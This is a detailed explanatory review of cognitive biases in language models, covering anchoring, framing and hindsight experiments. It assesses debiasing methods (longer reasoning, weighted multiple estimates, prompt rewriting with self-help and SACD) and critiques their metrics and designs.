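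Anchoring, the only bias that consistently ran in the human direction, was weakest in Qwen3-thinking (+0.11) and strongest in Claude without reasoning (+0.20). This is consistent with reasoning modestly reducing anchoring in particular. However, Kraishan found no reliable trend with token count for any of the six biases, though a test with five questions per bias could easily have missed a small trend. The results also only go up to about 3,400 tokens per answer, so they do not cover models that reason at much greater length.

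The average may have stayed flat because reasoning strengthens whichever answer a model is already leaning towards. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) reports this pattern for social bias, using pairs of prompts that should receive the same answer. If biased reasoning appeared partway through the chain-of-thought, further reasoning turned it into a confident difference between the two answers; otherwise, further reasoning made the model more confident in a fair answer. If judgements about anchors and frames behave similarly, longer reasoning would improve some decisions and worsen others, with little change overall. Kraishan's experiment did not test this explanation.

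### Restating the anchor

Kraishan's other correction, telling the model to restate the numbers in the prompt, slightly lowered average anchoring on all five questions. The average drop was 0.015, which is about a tenth of the original effect and equals 0.15 of a step on an 11-option scale.

The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .057). With so few questions, a count of rises and falls could never reach that threshold, because even five falls out of five give p = .063. More questions would settle whether the effect is real, but the effect would still be small.

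Kraishan added the instruction to the anchored prompts but not to the control prompts, so any general rise or fall in estimates that it caused would count as a change in anchoring.

Some evidence also suggests that dwelling on the anchor is linked to stronger anchoring. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* found that DeepSeek-R1's chains-of-thought contained fewer explicit mentions of the anchor on questions where anchoring was mild. This is only a correlation, since an anchor that influences the answer more may also come up more often in the reasoning. Still, restating the anchor needs testing on the specific model and task before anyone relies on it.

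### Earlier reports of weaker anchoring

Two papers from 2025 had reported more favourable results for reasoning. Huang and colleagues found the least anchoring in their two reasoning models, but the best non-reasoning model was only slightly worse. With high and low anchors, the average index was 0.278 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.321 for Qwen3 and 0.340 for GPT-4o. With irrelevant statements such as "The slot machine stopped on 114", answers moved by 11.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 11.4% for GPT-4o. They did not compare either reasoning model with a version without reasoning, so differences in size, training or knowledge could explain the ranking.

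The same paper tested a two-stage reasoning prompt meant to produce a similar benefit in two small models. The model first set a standard for its judgement and then answered. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of questions with clear anchoring fell from 34.7% to 24.7%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it went from 40.0% to 40.8%, because anchoring fell on questions with high and low anchors but rose from 35% to 50% on questions with irrelevant numbers.

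Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, studied anchoring in price negotiations. One model played a seller and another a buyer, bargaining over 161 products from online listings. In some negotiations, the researchers told the seller to open above its target price. In others, they also told the buyer about this tactic. Each condition had 322 negotiations. The researchers scored the buyer's result as

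buyer's score = (highest acceptable price − agreed price) ÷ (highest acceptable price − buyer's target price)

For scoring only, the highest acceptable price was set 70% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. In one example, the buyer hoped to rent an apartment for $1,530 and the seller wanted $2,550, so the highest acceptable price was $2,244. A loss of 0.40 in the buyer's score meant paying about $286 more.

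| Buyer | Score with an ordinary seller | Loss when the seller opened high | Loss when the buyer also knew the tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ lost less to the high opening price than Qwen2.5, the model it was built from. OpenAI's o1 did no better than GPT-4o without a warning about the tactic. When the buyer received no warning, then, only QwQ fits the paper's general conclusion that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring. Reasoning may instead help a model act on a warning, at least for o1, whose loss halved when it was warned, while GPT-4o's fell only slightly. The reasoning models also got better prices in every condition, but this is a different advantage from resisting an anchor.

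An opening price also differs from a dice roll because it carries some information about what the seller will accept, and a seller who starts high may continue to bargain from a higher position. The buyer's loss therefore reflects more than biased judgement. The buyers' own reports would not have revealed the problem either. In 32 of 50 negotiations between two copies of GPT-4o that were examined more closely, the buyer reported more satisfaction after a high opening price, despite higher agreed prices, possibly because it had won a larger concession.

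These studies contradict the 2026 results less than their conclusions suggest. They allow for weaker anchoring in some reasoning models, while Kraishan found no general protection across six biases. Reasoning has a clearer benefit when the model can calculate the answer, as Jhang's experiments with several estimates also show.

### Averaging one person's guesses

Averaging many people's guesses often gives a better answer than asking one person, because some guess too high and others too low. Averaging several guesses from the same person also helps, but less. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) repeated an earlier experiment and found that the average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than a single guess, whether the second guess came immediately or three weeks later. The paper's *Corrigendum* (2015) gives sample sizes of 471 and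 140 people.

*Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* reports that the robustness of the effect is still disputed. The paper starts from the experiment that Hills used to support asking "Could you be wrong?", in which people dated historical events twice. Asking them to assume that their first date was wrong is meant to make them draw on different knowledge for the second guess, so that they are less likely to repeat the same error. Different people are also less likely to make the same error, which is why *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, a study of people matching unfamiliar faces, predicted a larger gain from combining different people's decisions than from combining one person's repeated decisions.

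The benefit depends on how closely the errors resemble each other. If all guesses vary equally and r is the correlation between any two of them, then for n guesses

variance of the average = variance of one guess × (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

Suppose an anchor raises every guess by 15 units on average, and each guess also has a random error with a standard deviation of 20. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is then 25 for one guess. Averaging five guesses reduces it to 17.5 if their random errors are independent, but only to 23.7 if those errors have a correlation of 0.8. Even averaging thousands of independent guesses could not bring it below 15, because averaging reduces random error but not the shared shift, so several estimates can correct anchoring only if some of them are unaffected by the anchor.

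Five estimates in a single response are particularly unlikely to be independent. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, so each estimate depends on the anchor and on any earlier estimates. Separate calls would prevent one estimate from influencing the next, but every call would still contain the anchor.

### Five estimates and a weighted average

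Jhang's November 2026 study tests this one-response method on current models. The model gives five estimates and a weight for each, according to how likely it thinks that estimate is, and a program calculates the weighted average. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol read about Tomasz, a keen hiker who records every bird species he sees. It then estimated the probability that Tomasz drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Its estimates were 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10:

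(0.15 × 0.5) + (0.30 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.15 × 3) + (0.10 × 5) = 1.925%

When asked for one number in a separate call, the model answered 2%. The five estimates look more like a spread around one guess than five separate attempts at the problem, although we can't tell from one example how the model produced them.

The main study covered anchoring, hindsight, base rates, the probability of combined events, and preferences for existing or default options. It tested six configurations of five models. Jhang chose 45 tests in advance, after ruling out others in trial runs, and 11 gave a confirmed result. However, many of the 45 tests checked whether a bias existed at all. Only 21 compared five estimates with one, and five of those confirmed a difference. All five concerned hindsight bias, in which knowing an outcome changes how likely it seems to have been.

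The only confirmed effect clearly above Jhang's threshold for practical importance was harmful. gpt-oss-120b was told that an outcome had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Its average error was 7.2 percentage points with one estimate and 17.9 with five. GPT-6.1 Sol's error on the same task rose from 0 to 0.9 points, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's fell from 24.9 to 20.7.

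Part of the harm may arise because no estimate can exceed 100%. When the correct answer is 100%, a model that offers a range of values necessarily lowers its average. Claude's single estimates were further from the limit, which left room for improvement.

The two remaining differences were modest improvements. When asked to ignore a known outcome and predict from the situation alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort rated the outcome as less likely than they had before learning of it. With five estimates, this shift went from −3.2 to −1.4 points for Claude and from −4.0 to +0.5 points for Gemini.

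### Anchoring in the current models

The table gives the average logarithmic anchoring index for the numbers that Jhang attributed to a random generator or to a reliable source. The last column shows how often the model gave the correct answer in 20 trial estimates without an anchor.

| Model | Random source, one estimate | Random source, five estimates | Reliable source, one estimate | Reliable source, five estimates | Answers already known |
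|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 80% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | 0.34 | −0.37 | 0.60 | 15% |

The random numbers hardly affected the commercial models' answers even with one estimate, so there was almost no anchoring to correct. These models could also already answer most of the questions correctly, so their low scores are weaker evidence of resistance to anchoring. Claude was the only model for which Jhang formally tested whether five estimates reduced anchoring. The index changed by −0.06, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.05, so the test did not confirm a benefit.

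Qwen3-8B shows the largest apparent improvement, a drop of 0.61, but also the greatest uncertainty, with an interval from −1.99 to +0.77. Its negative index for the reliable source also suggests that its answers are erratic.

Similar variation lay behind the average for gpt-oss-120b. Its index was 0.04 with one estimate (interval −0.92 to 0.97) and 0.20 with five (interval 0.03 to 0.42). The method made the model's answers more consistent, which revealed a modest pull towards the random number.

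Using five estimates instead of one can also weaken the influence of relevant information. In another experiment, models judged which of two everyday options was better for someone, after an independent adviser who knew the person's circumstances had recommended one option or the other. The adviser's choice changed the probability gpt-oss-120b gave an option by 50 percentage points with one estimate and by 27 with five. For Gemini at high effort, the change fell from 72 to 58 points, and it fell for every other model except GPT-6.1 Sol. There is no correct weight for this advice, and the single estimates may have given it too much. But a user who takes five estimates to remove irrelevant influences would also reduce relevant ones.

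### Asking for weights

The weights let a model give less influence to its doubtful estimates. Jhang later ran a preregistered experiment to test whether they are the useful part, using Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 Super 120B and Spark X2.6. In some problems, the model had to update a probability from evidence. In others, it had to work out the same overall success rate from either the success rates or the matching failure rates of two groups. The framing gap is the difference between its answers to these two wordings. The table gives average errors and framing gaps in percentage points.

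| Request | Error in updating | Error in framing problems | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights raised all three measures, by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points. Jhang then calculated both plain and weighted averages from the responses that contained weights. Using the weights lowered the three measures by only 0.05 to 0.07 points. The harm therefore came almost entirely from requesting weights, which changed the models' estimates. The experiment does not show why the request changed them.

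On framing problems, weighted estimates reduced the average error from 7.89 with a single estimate to 2.13, mostly because Gemma's error fell by 31.5 points. The average error of the other three models rose by 2.8 points.

Step-by-step arithmetic almost eliminated the errors and removed the framing gap. This is the clearest case for longer reasoning, and it fits with Kraishan's results. A model can calculate an overall success rate and get the same answer from either wording, but a management decision has no right answer that it can calculate to correct its first impression.

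How a model is told to reason matters even when the answer can be calculated. In an exploratory experiment, Jhang had models write a starting probability, an adjustment for the evidence and a final estimate. On framing problems, this reduced Nemotron's average error from 14.9 to 10.2 points but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 13.7 to 28.5 and Qwen3-8B's from 13.0 to 29.8. The framing problems required a weighted average of two groups, while the steps were designed for a different calculation.

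The benefits of promising variations can also disappear in larger tests. In a pilot with only four probability problems per format, GPT-4o-mini's average error was 10.9 points with one estimate and 19.3 with five. The error was 7.3 points when the model wrote one estimate first and then five more in ascending order. Jhang then tested these two changes separately in a preregistered experiment on four other models. Starting with one estimate lowered the average error on probability problems by 0.17 points and ascending order raised it by 0.51, but neither effect was distinguishable from zero.

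For decisions between fixed options, error fell slightly when the model's probabilities were rescaled afterwards instead of being required to add up to 100%. Jhang tested this by asking for the probabilities of three options, exactly one of which had to be true. Rescaling reduced the average error from 8.7 points to 7.4. Asking about each option in a separate call gave 7.0, which was not a reliable further improvement. Neither change reliably increased how often the model gave the highest probability to the best option.

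Several estimates may be more useful for showing uncertainty than for correcting bias. In an analysis that Jhang added after seeing the main results, widely spread estimates tended to go with larger errors on the anchoring questions in all six configurations. When GPT-6.1 Sol answered without an anchor, its typical error was about 3% on the half of the questions with the closest estimates and a factor of about 1.5 on the other half. A user could run the more compute-intensive comparison with and without the cue only when the estimates disagree, but would first need to choose a cutoff for disagreement and test it on new questions. Close agreement would not rule out bias, since an anchor can pull all five estimates toward the same value.

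## Rewriting the prompt before the decision

Warnings, longer reasoning and repeated estimates all leave the cue in the prompt. Prompt rewriting tries to remove it before the model decides. In one call, a model removes or neutralises whatever might bias the decision, and in another it answers the rewritten prompt. The second call needs a new conversation, because the old one still contains the original wording. If the rewrite removes the cue and changes nothing else, the model gives its control answer. A rewrite can fail either by leaving the cue in or by altering the rest of the question.

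### One rewrite per prompt

In *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs* (2024), Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues introduced this correction and called it "self-help". They tested it on BiasBuster, their set of 13,465 prompts about student admissions. The applicants were invented so that the cases could not have appeared in the models' training data. The prompts cover anchoring, framing, judging mathematical ability by gender, favouring a student the professor already works with (status quo bias), and favouring options listed early (primacy bias). The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2, all long out of date by late 2026.

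The model receives an instruction to rewrite the prompt "such that a reviewer would not be biased by cognitive bias". The instruction does not mention a particular bias or include examples, so the user does not need to know what is wrong with the prompt.

Self-help worked most clearly on framing. Each model read an applicant's profile and answered either whether it would admit the student or whether it would reject the student. The table gives the share of applicants admitted under each wording. The warning was "Be mindful to not be biased by cognitive bias."

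| Model | Original prompt (admit / reject wording) | With warning | After self-help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 37.5% / 78.0% | 36.0% / 83.0% | 27.0% / 28.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.5% / 52.0% | 55.5% / 52.0% | 43.5% / 51.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.2% / 6.2% | 15.3% / 14.3% | 35.5% / 31.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2% / 0.0% | 2.0% / 7.8% | 46.2% / 39.5% |

Self-help cut the gap between GPT-4's admission rates under the two framings from 40.5 percentage points to 1, while the warning widened it to 47. The rewrite could neutralise this frame because the frame was in the question, not in the description of an outcome. In a published example, "Will you admit this student?" became "What is your decision for this applicant?" Self-help worked less well for GPT-3.5, whose 16.5-point gap became an 8-point gap in the other direction. The published comparison has no admission rates for a neutral wording, so it is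 unclear whether GPT-4's two nearly equal rates match the rate it would produce without a frame.

A small gender gap could hide a poor result. After self-help, Llama 2 7B treated the sexes almost alike by rejecting nearly everyone. The share it judged to be good at mathematics fell from 25.7% to 7.7% for women and from 57.8% to 7.3% for men. GPT-3.5's gap grew from 8.5 to 15 percentage points, probably because its rewrites reduced the number of prompts that mentioned gender by only 8.9%, whereas GPT-4's removed gender every time.

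Echterhoff and colleagues conclude that more capable models are better at rewriting prompts. The gender results fit that conclusion, but the framing results do not. Llama 2 13B removed the biased wording from every framing prompt, while GPT-3.5 left it in 17.2% of them.

Removing a cue works whichever way it moves the answer, so nobody has to know the direction first. In the status quo test, every model except GPT-4 chose the student from the professor's lab less often when the prompt mentioned the connection, the reverse of the human bias. An instruction to resist favouring that student would have made these models' bias worse.

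### Anchoring across a sequence of applicants

Anchoring accounts for 5,449 of the BiasBuster prompts, more than any other bias. The anchor in these prompts is the model's own earlier decisions rather than a number. The model judges applicants one after another in a single conversation, with all the earlier profiles and decisions still in its context. The researchers then present the same applicants in different orders. If earlier decisions affect later ones, the decision on an applicant will depend on who came before. The effect can run in either direction. The paper gives the human example of an admissions officer who has just rejected ten students and may be more inclined to accept the eleventh.

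For each applicant, let s be the share of orders in which the model admits that person, and a the model's overall admission rate. The paper measures consistency as the distance between the two pairs of admission and rejection rates, scaled to a maximum of 1:

d = √[(s − a)² + ((1 − s) − (1 − a))²] ÷ √2

The two squared terms are equal, so this is the absolute difference between s and a. With an overall admission rate of 30%, an applicant admitted in every order scores 0.7, and one rejected in every order scores 0.3. An applicant admitted in 30% of the orders scores 0, since that rate suggests the model's decisions about that person are not consistent. The reported figure is the average over all applicants, and a higher average means more consistent decisions.

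This average also depends on how strict the model is. A model that always repeats its decision on each applicant can score at most 2a(1 − a), where a is its admission rate. That is 0.42 at a rate of 30% but about 0.10 at 5%, so a strict, perfectly consistent model can score worse than a less strict, inconsistent one. The measure also lacks a control, such as the model's decision on each applicant seen alone.

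Self-help could not rewrite these prompts because the cue was the model's record of its own decisions. Instead, the researchers showed the model all the profiles and its decisions at the end and asked it to change any decisions that might be biased.

| Model | Decisions changed in the review | d originally | d after the review | d with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.2% | 0.362 | 0.362 | 0.200 |
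| GPT-4 | 17.5% | 0.250 | 0.283 | 0.105 |
| Llama 2 13B | 52.1% | 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.317 |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.9% | 0.079 | 0.106 | 0.244 |

GPT-4 became slightly more consistent, but GPT-3.5 did not. Llama 2 13B became less consistent and changed about as many decisions as it would have by tossing a coin for each applicant. Echterhoff and colleagues recommend leaving such reviews to more capable models. But the models were reviewing their decisions with the anchors visible, so the test is weak evidence of how well rewriting the prompt works against an anchor.

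### A loop that checks before it rewrites

Self-help rewrites every prompt, including those that contain no cue, and it does so only once. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, designed a method to fix both problems. The version of April 2025 calls it "self-debiasing", and later versions call it self-adaptive cognitive debiasing, or SACD. It works as follows:

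1. The model splits the prompt into sentences and decides for each whether it might bias the decision. If it flags none, the prompt goes to the decision unchanged.
2. If it flags any, the model names the bias in each flagged sentence and gives its reasons.
3. The model rewrites the prompt in the light of that analysis, with an instruction to keep the task the same.
4. The rewritten prompt goes back to step 1.

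In an invented example, a prompt has four sentences. The first is a question about whether a central bank's statement is hawkish (leaning towards higher interest rates) or dovish (leaning towards lower ones). The second is a claim that most people think it is dovish. The third is a threat of severe punishment for wrongly answering "hawkish", with none for wrongly answering "dovish". The fourth is the statement itself: "Further increases may be needed to bring inflation down." In this example, the model overlooks the threat at first.

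| Round | Flagged sentence | Bias named | Sentences left in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The majority's opinion | Bandwagon effect | Question, threat, statement |
| 2 | The threat | Loss aversion | Question, statement |
| 3 | None | – | Question, statement |

The model then answers the two remaining sentences, which contain all the necessary information. If each step takes one call, this prompt requires eight calls, with three in each of the first two rounds, one for the last check and one for the decision. A prompt that passes the first check requires two, the same number as self-help.

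In one published example, the prompt contained three biasing cues: a misleading statistic, the majority's opinion and a threat. Using self-help, GPT-3.5 deleted the statistic but kept the opinion, and it turned the threat into a request to classify the statement "without fear of punishment". It then gave the majority's wrong answer. SACD, whose loop is meant to prevent this kind of failure, removed all three cues.

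### Results with planted cues

Lyu and colleagues tested the method on financial, medical and legal questions, each with two possible answers. The financial task was to classify sentences from US Federal Reserve meetings as hawkish or dovish. The medical task used yes/no research questions drawn from abstracts, and the legal task used questions about citizenship and licences. They tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B on 500 questions in each condition, and GPT-4o on 100. Later versions of the paper add a fourth model.

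The researchers added one of three cues to each prompt, or all three together. The availability cue stated that 70% of the answers in the set were the wrong option. The bandwagon cue said that most people favoured that option. The loss aversion cue threatened punishment for a mistaken choice of only one option, the correct one. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy on the financial task.

| Method | No cue | One cue (average of three) | All three cues |
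|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 97.0% | 65.3% | 1.6% |
| Warning | 90.6% | 71.1% | 6.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.8% | 73.9% | 27.2% |
| Reflexion | 79.6% | 59.4% | 1.0% |
| Multi-agent debate | 90.0% | 60.2% | 1.2% |
| Few-shot debiasing | 50.0% | 40.0% | 24.8% |
| Self-help | 81.8% | 67.6% | 45.6% |
| SACD | 83.0% | 85.4% | 84.8% |

Averaged over the four conditions with a cue, accuracy was 49.4% without correction, 62.1% with self-help and 85.3% with SACD. GPT-4o's first rewrite was good enough that the loop added little. Its accuracy rose from 61.5% without correction to 92.5% with self-help and 95.0% with SACD. Nearly all of the difference between the two methods came from the prompts with three cues, where a single rewrite is most likely to miss something. On the legal task, self-help lowered GPT-3.5's average accuracy on prompts with cues from 55.8% to 48.3%, while SACD raised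 it to 84.6%.

Few-shot debiasing puts examples of biased and unbiased behaviour into the prompt. It was the worst method on the financial task for two of the three models. GPT-4o's accuracy on prompts without a cue fell from 98% to 32%, well below chance, which suggests that the examples pushed it towards wrong answers. Echterhoff and colleagues had seen similar failures. After one contrasting example, GPT-3.5 judged 0.5% of the women and none of the men to be good at mathematics. Examples have to illustrate the bias without introducing a cue themselves, and they make the prompt much longer.

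Reflexion and multi-agent debate are general methods for improving answers. With Reflexion, a model criticises its own answer and tries again, and in the debate, three copies of the model discuss their answers until they agree. Lyu and colleagues attribute the two methods' poor results to the feedback: the critic or the other debaters have read the same cue, so they may reinforce its effect. In the medical task, Reflexion lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on prompts with the loss aversion cue from 61.4% to 23.2%. But self-criticism does not always amplify a bias, since Reflexion raised GPT-4o's accuracy on financial prompts with all three cues from 19% to 49%.

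Later work on other biases suggests that whether self-correction helps depends on the model and its training. *Self-Debias* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.5 points on average across tests of social bias and general ability when asked to correct itself, but benefited from doing so after training for that purpose. Yin and colleagues tested larger LLM judges, which benefited from self-critique without such training. A separate critic trained to detect biases was less reliable. On three types of bias outside its training, it lowered accuracy in five of the nine combinations of judge and bias.

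### Which steps do the work

Lyu and colleagues removed the parts of SACD one at a time and ran GPT-3.5 again to find out which parts matter. The first figure in each cell is the average accuracy over all five conditions, and the second is the accuracy on prompts without a cue.

| Version | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SACD | 84.8% / 83.0% | 77.4% / 76.8% | 83.8% / 80.8% |
| Without the initial check | 81.5% / 82.0% | 63.4% / 64.8% | 70.4% / 62.2% |
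| Without naming the bias | 77.2% / 80.6% | 68.3% / 74.6% | 67.2% / 80.2% |
| Without either (self-help) | 66.0% / 81.8% | 65.8% / 68.4% | 53.0% / 71.6% |

Without the initial check, the model rewrote every prompt, which lowered accuracy on clean prompts by 12 points in medicine and 18.6 in law, but only 1 in finance. Presumably, either the check did little to stop GPT-3.5 from rewriting clean finance prompts, or the rewrites of the prompts it flagged caused most of the accuracy loss.

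Removing the check also removed the loop, because the check determined when the model stopped. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of checking from the effect of repetition. Accuracy fell most on prompts with three cues, from 71.2% to 35.0% in medicine and from 78.4% to 43.2% in law, and the loss of repetition probably explains much of that drop.

Asking the model to name the bias helped even when the prompt contained none, probably because having to name and justify a bias gives the model another chance to correct itself after flagging a harmless sentence. But in the medical task, naming without checking was no better than plain self-help (63.4% against 65.8%).

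The loop ran for up to three rounds in these tests, and the first produced most of the improvement. The second and third rounds together contributed 7.2 of the 25.9 points gained in average accuracy in finance, 5.4 of 37.2 in medicine and 5.8 of 20.3 in law. One round is enough for most prompts with a single cue, so the later rounds mainly help prompts with several. A user who expects at most one cue could stop after the first rewrite, which would save model calls and give the model fewer chances to change something it should leave alone.

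### Cues that always point to the wrong answer

These experiments did not test anchoring. Their cues were also unusually easy to remove, since each was a separate statement that the question did not need. An anchor can appear in a sentence that also contains necessary information, as in "The three-bedroom house, listed at $400,000, needs a new roof". A sentence-by-sentence check can flag this sentence, but the rewriter must then decide whether to remove the price and, if so, keep the rest.

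Every planted cue favoured the wrong option, so deleting it could only help. A method that always rejected the option the cue favoured would have scored even better, although its answers would still have depended on the cue. To detect this, half of the cues would have to favour the correct answer. A good correction would then lower accuracy on that half to the model's level without the cue, and that drop would have to be scored as a success.

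The availability cue is open to another objection, because telling a model that 70% of the answers are B gives it ordinary base-rate evidence. Suppose the text alone makes a model 60% sure of A, or odds of 3 to 2. Taking the statistic at face value multiplies these odds by 3/7, giving 9 to 14, or a 39% chance of A, so a careful reasoner would switch to B. A reasoner who started out 90% sure of A would still be 79% sure and would keep that answer. Sound reasoning from a false premise would therefore produce some of the errors that the paper attributes to bias. On a real task with a true statistic, removing it would discard valid evidence rather than correct a bias.

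The loss aversion cue has a similar problem. It attaches a severe punishment to one mistake and none to the other, rather than setting a loss against an equal gain. Even an unbiased person who only wanted to avoid punishment would choose the unpunished option every time. GPT-4o nearly did this on the medical task, where its accuracy was 4%. The threat should not change a judgement about what a medical abstract says, so removing it from that task is reasonable. But in a real treatment decision, the consequences of different mistakes are among the things a doctor most needs to consider.

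### What rewriting does to a clean prompt

The April 2025 version of the paper includes prompts that contain no cue, and they are that version's only direct evidence of how much harm a needless rewrite does. Later versions leave these prompts out.

| Task | Model | Original prompt | After self-help | After SACD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | GPT-3.5 | 97.0% | 81.8% | 83.0% |
| Finance | GPT-4o | 98.0% | 91.0% | 98.0% |
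| Finance | Llama 3 70B | 100.0% | 76.8% | 90.0% |
| Medicine | GPT-3.5 | 93.4% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Medicine | GPT-4o | 94.0% | 69.0% | 91.0% |
| Medicine | Llama 3 70B | 97.4% | 59.2% | 94.4% |
| Law | GPT-3.5 | 94.2% | 71.6% | 80.8% |
| Law | GPT-4o | 98.0% | 81.0% | 98.0% |
| Law | Llama 3 70B | 94.2% | 66.0% | 95.4% |

Self-help lowered accuracy in all nine cases, by 22 points on average. SACD lowered it by 6.5 points on average, but the loss varied widely by model. GPT-3.5 lost between 13 and 17 points on every task, while GPT-4o lost 3 points in medicine and nothing in the other two. The original prompts left almost no room for improvement, so these figures could show harm but hardly any benefit. Adding only the one-sentence warning also lowered accuracy on clean prompts, by 5.6 points on average, so SACD was not much more harmful than the warning.

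The results on clean prompts also help to explain the remaining errors on the biased ones. With SACD, GPT-3.5 answered 83.0% of the financial questions correctly without a cue and 85.3% with one. The cues therefore no longer lowered its accuracy, and the rewriting itself kept it below the original 97.0%.

On the legal task, GPT-3.5 with SACD did better with the availability cue (91.4%) than without a cue (80.8%). If SACD only restored the clean prompt, adding the cue should not improve the result. Perhaps a real cue gave the model something obvious to remove, while on a clean prompt it looked for a problem and altered the question. The model may also have avoided the answer the cue recommended, which was always wrong. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations.

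Whether SACD helps overall depends on how often prompts contain a cue, as with any detector that raises false alarms. For GPT-3.5 on the financial task, it lost 14.0 points on clean prompts and gained 20.1 on prompts with one cue, so it would improve results overall only if more than 41% of prompts contained a cue. For self-help, the threshold is 87%. For GPT-4o on the medical task, SACD lost 3.0 points and gained 47.3, so the threshold is only 6%. GPT-4o had no measured loss on clean prompts in the financial and legal tasks, though 100 questions are too few to rule out a small one. Lyu and colleagues report averages over all five conditions, which give clean prompts a weight of one fifth, as if four out of five prompts in ordinary use contained a cue.

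### Facts that disappear in the rewrite

In one published example, a needless rewrite made a sound prompt worse. The original prompt asked the model to classify an economic phenomenon and included a sentence saying that large trade deficits could eventually trigger disruptive changes in prices and interest rates. Self-help turned this into a general request for insight into the effects of trade deficits. Because the new prompt no longer made clear what to classify, the model chose the wrong category.

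GPT-4's rewrites in BiasBuster contain subtler changes. In the gender example, GPT-4 removes the student's gender, as intended, but also omits that she comes from Myanmar. In the status quo example, it removes the professor's summer with Student A. The researchers count that summer as the cue, since the prompt has no information about how it went, but a real professor would have learned a good deal about the student from it. In the same rewrite, GPT-4 also describes the choice as "a hypothetical scenario" and asks for the "best fit for your lab", a criterion that was not in the original.

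Longer prompts are harder to rewrite. In *BiasFreeBench*, Xu, He and colleagues (2025) tested self-help against social stereotypes with seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B. On short multiple-choice questions, self-help raised the average share of unbiased responses from 54% to 85%, while a warning raised it to only 63%. On five-turn conversations, the warning worked better, raising the share from 71% to 92%, while self-help raised it to only 76%. Xu and colleagues attribute self-help's weaker result on conversations to the difficulty of rewriting a long text coherently, and found that 3.81% of the responses no longer matched the original query.

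The scoring in the short test also cannot show whether a rewrite lost useful facts. The researchers used only questions whose context does not settle the answer, and they counted "it cannot be determined" as unbiased. A rewrite that removed everything useful from the prompt would lead to that response and get full marks.

*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) shows that asking another model whether a rewrite preserves the original meaning is an unreliable safeguard. The experiment planted one small change of meaning in a scientific text, such as a change in how certain or how frequent something is, and asked four LLM judges to check it. The judges saw the change either alone or inside a broader rewrite that contained the same altered sentence word for word. The broader rewrite raised the rate of wrong approvals by between 23 and 60 percentage points, depending on the judge. Prompt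 rewriting creates this situation because the model often rephrases the whole text while removing one sentence.

Giving the judges a short checklist of the text's commitments reduced wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points. Only three of the eight comparisons met the study's preset requirements for complete data and controls, but every effect stayed in the same direction whatever values Kaliutau assumed for the missing answers.

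A more concrete check uses questions with exact answers. *When Less is More* (2026), a study of how models compress and reconstruct text, has one model write questions whose answers must appear word for word in the original. The questions target details that paraphrasing tends to lose, such as items in a list, who did what to whom, and what caused what. Another model then tries to answer them from the new text alone. For the mathematics applicant, one such question would be "Which country is the student from?", which a model could not answer from GPT-4's rewrite.

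The deletion may be right even if the rewrite fails the question. The country may be irrelevant to mathematical ability and could bias the decision, so someone still has to judge whether it belongs in the prompt. The check shows the user the omission before the decision. It will not find additions, such as the hypothetical scenario. Finding those requires questions written from the rewrite and answered from the original.

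Much of the problem would disappear if the model chose only which words to delete and a program removed them, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. A reviewer would then need to check only the list of deleted passages. In the house example, the program could remove the listing price and leave the bedrooms and the roof. Deletion would not work for a biased frame like the admissions question, which the model has to replace with a neutral one, but that replacement is a single sentence and easy to inspect.

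## Detecting and suppressing a bias inside the model

Prompt rewriting works only if a model can find the cue in the text and remove it cleanly. Researchers can also leave the prompt unchanged and alter the model's internal calculations as it produces an answer.

A language model converts each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention components copy information between tokens, and feed-forward components process each token's list separately. The numbers at any stage are called the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers for each token. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to score every possible next token, and higher scores mean higher probabilities.

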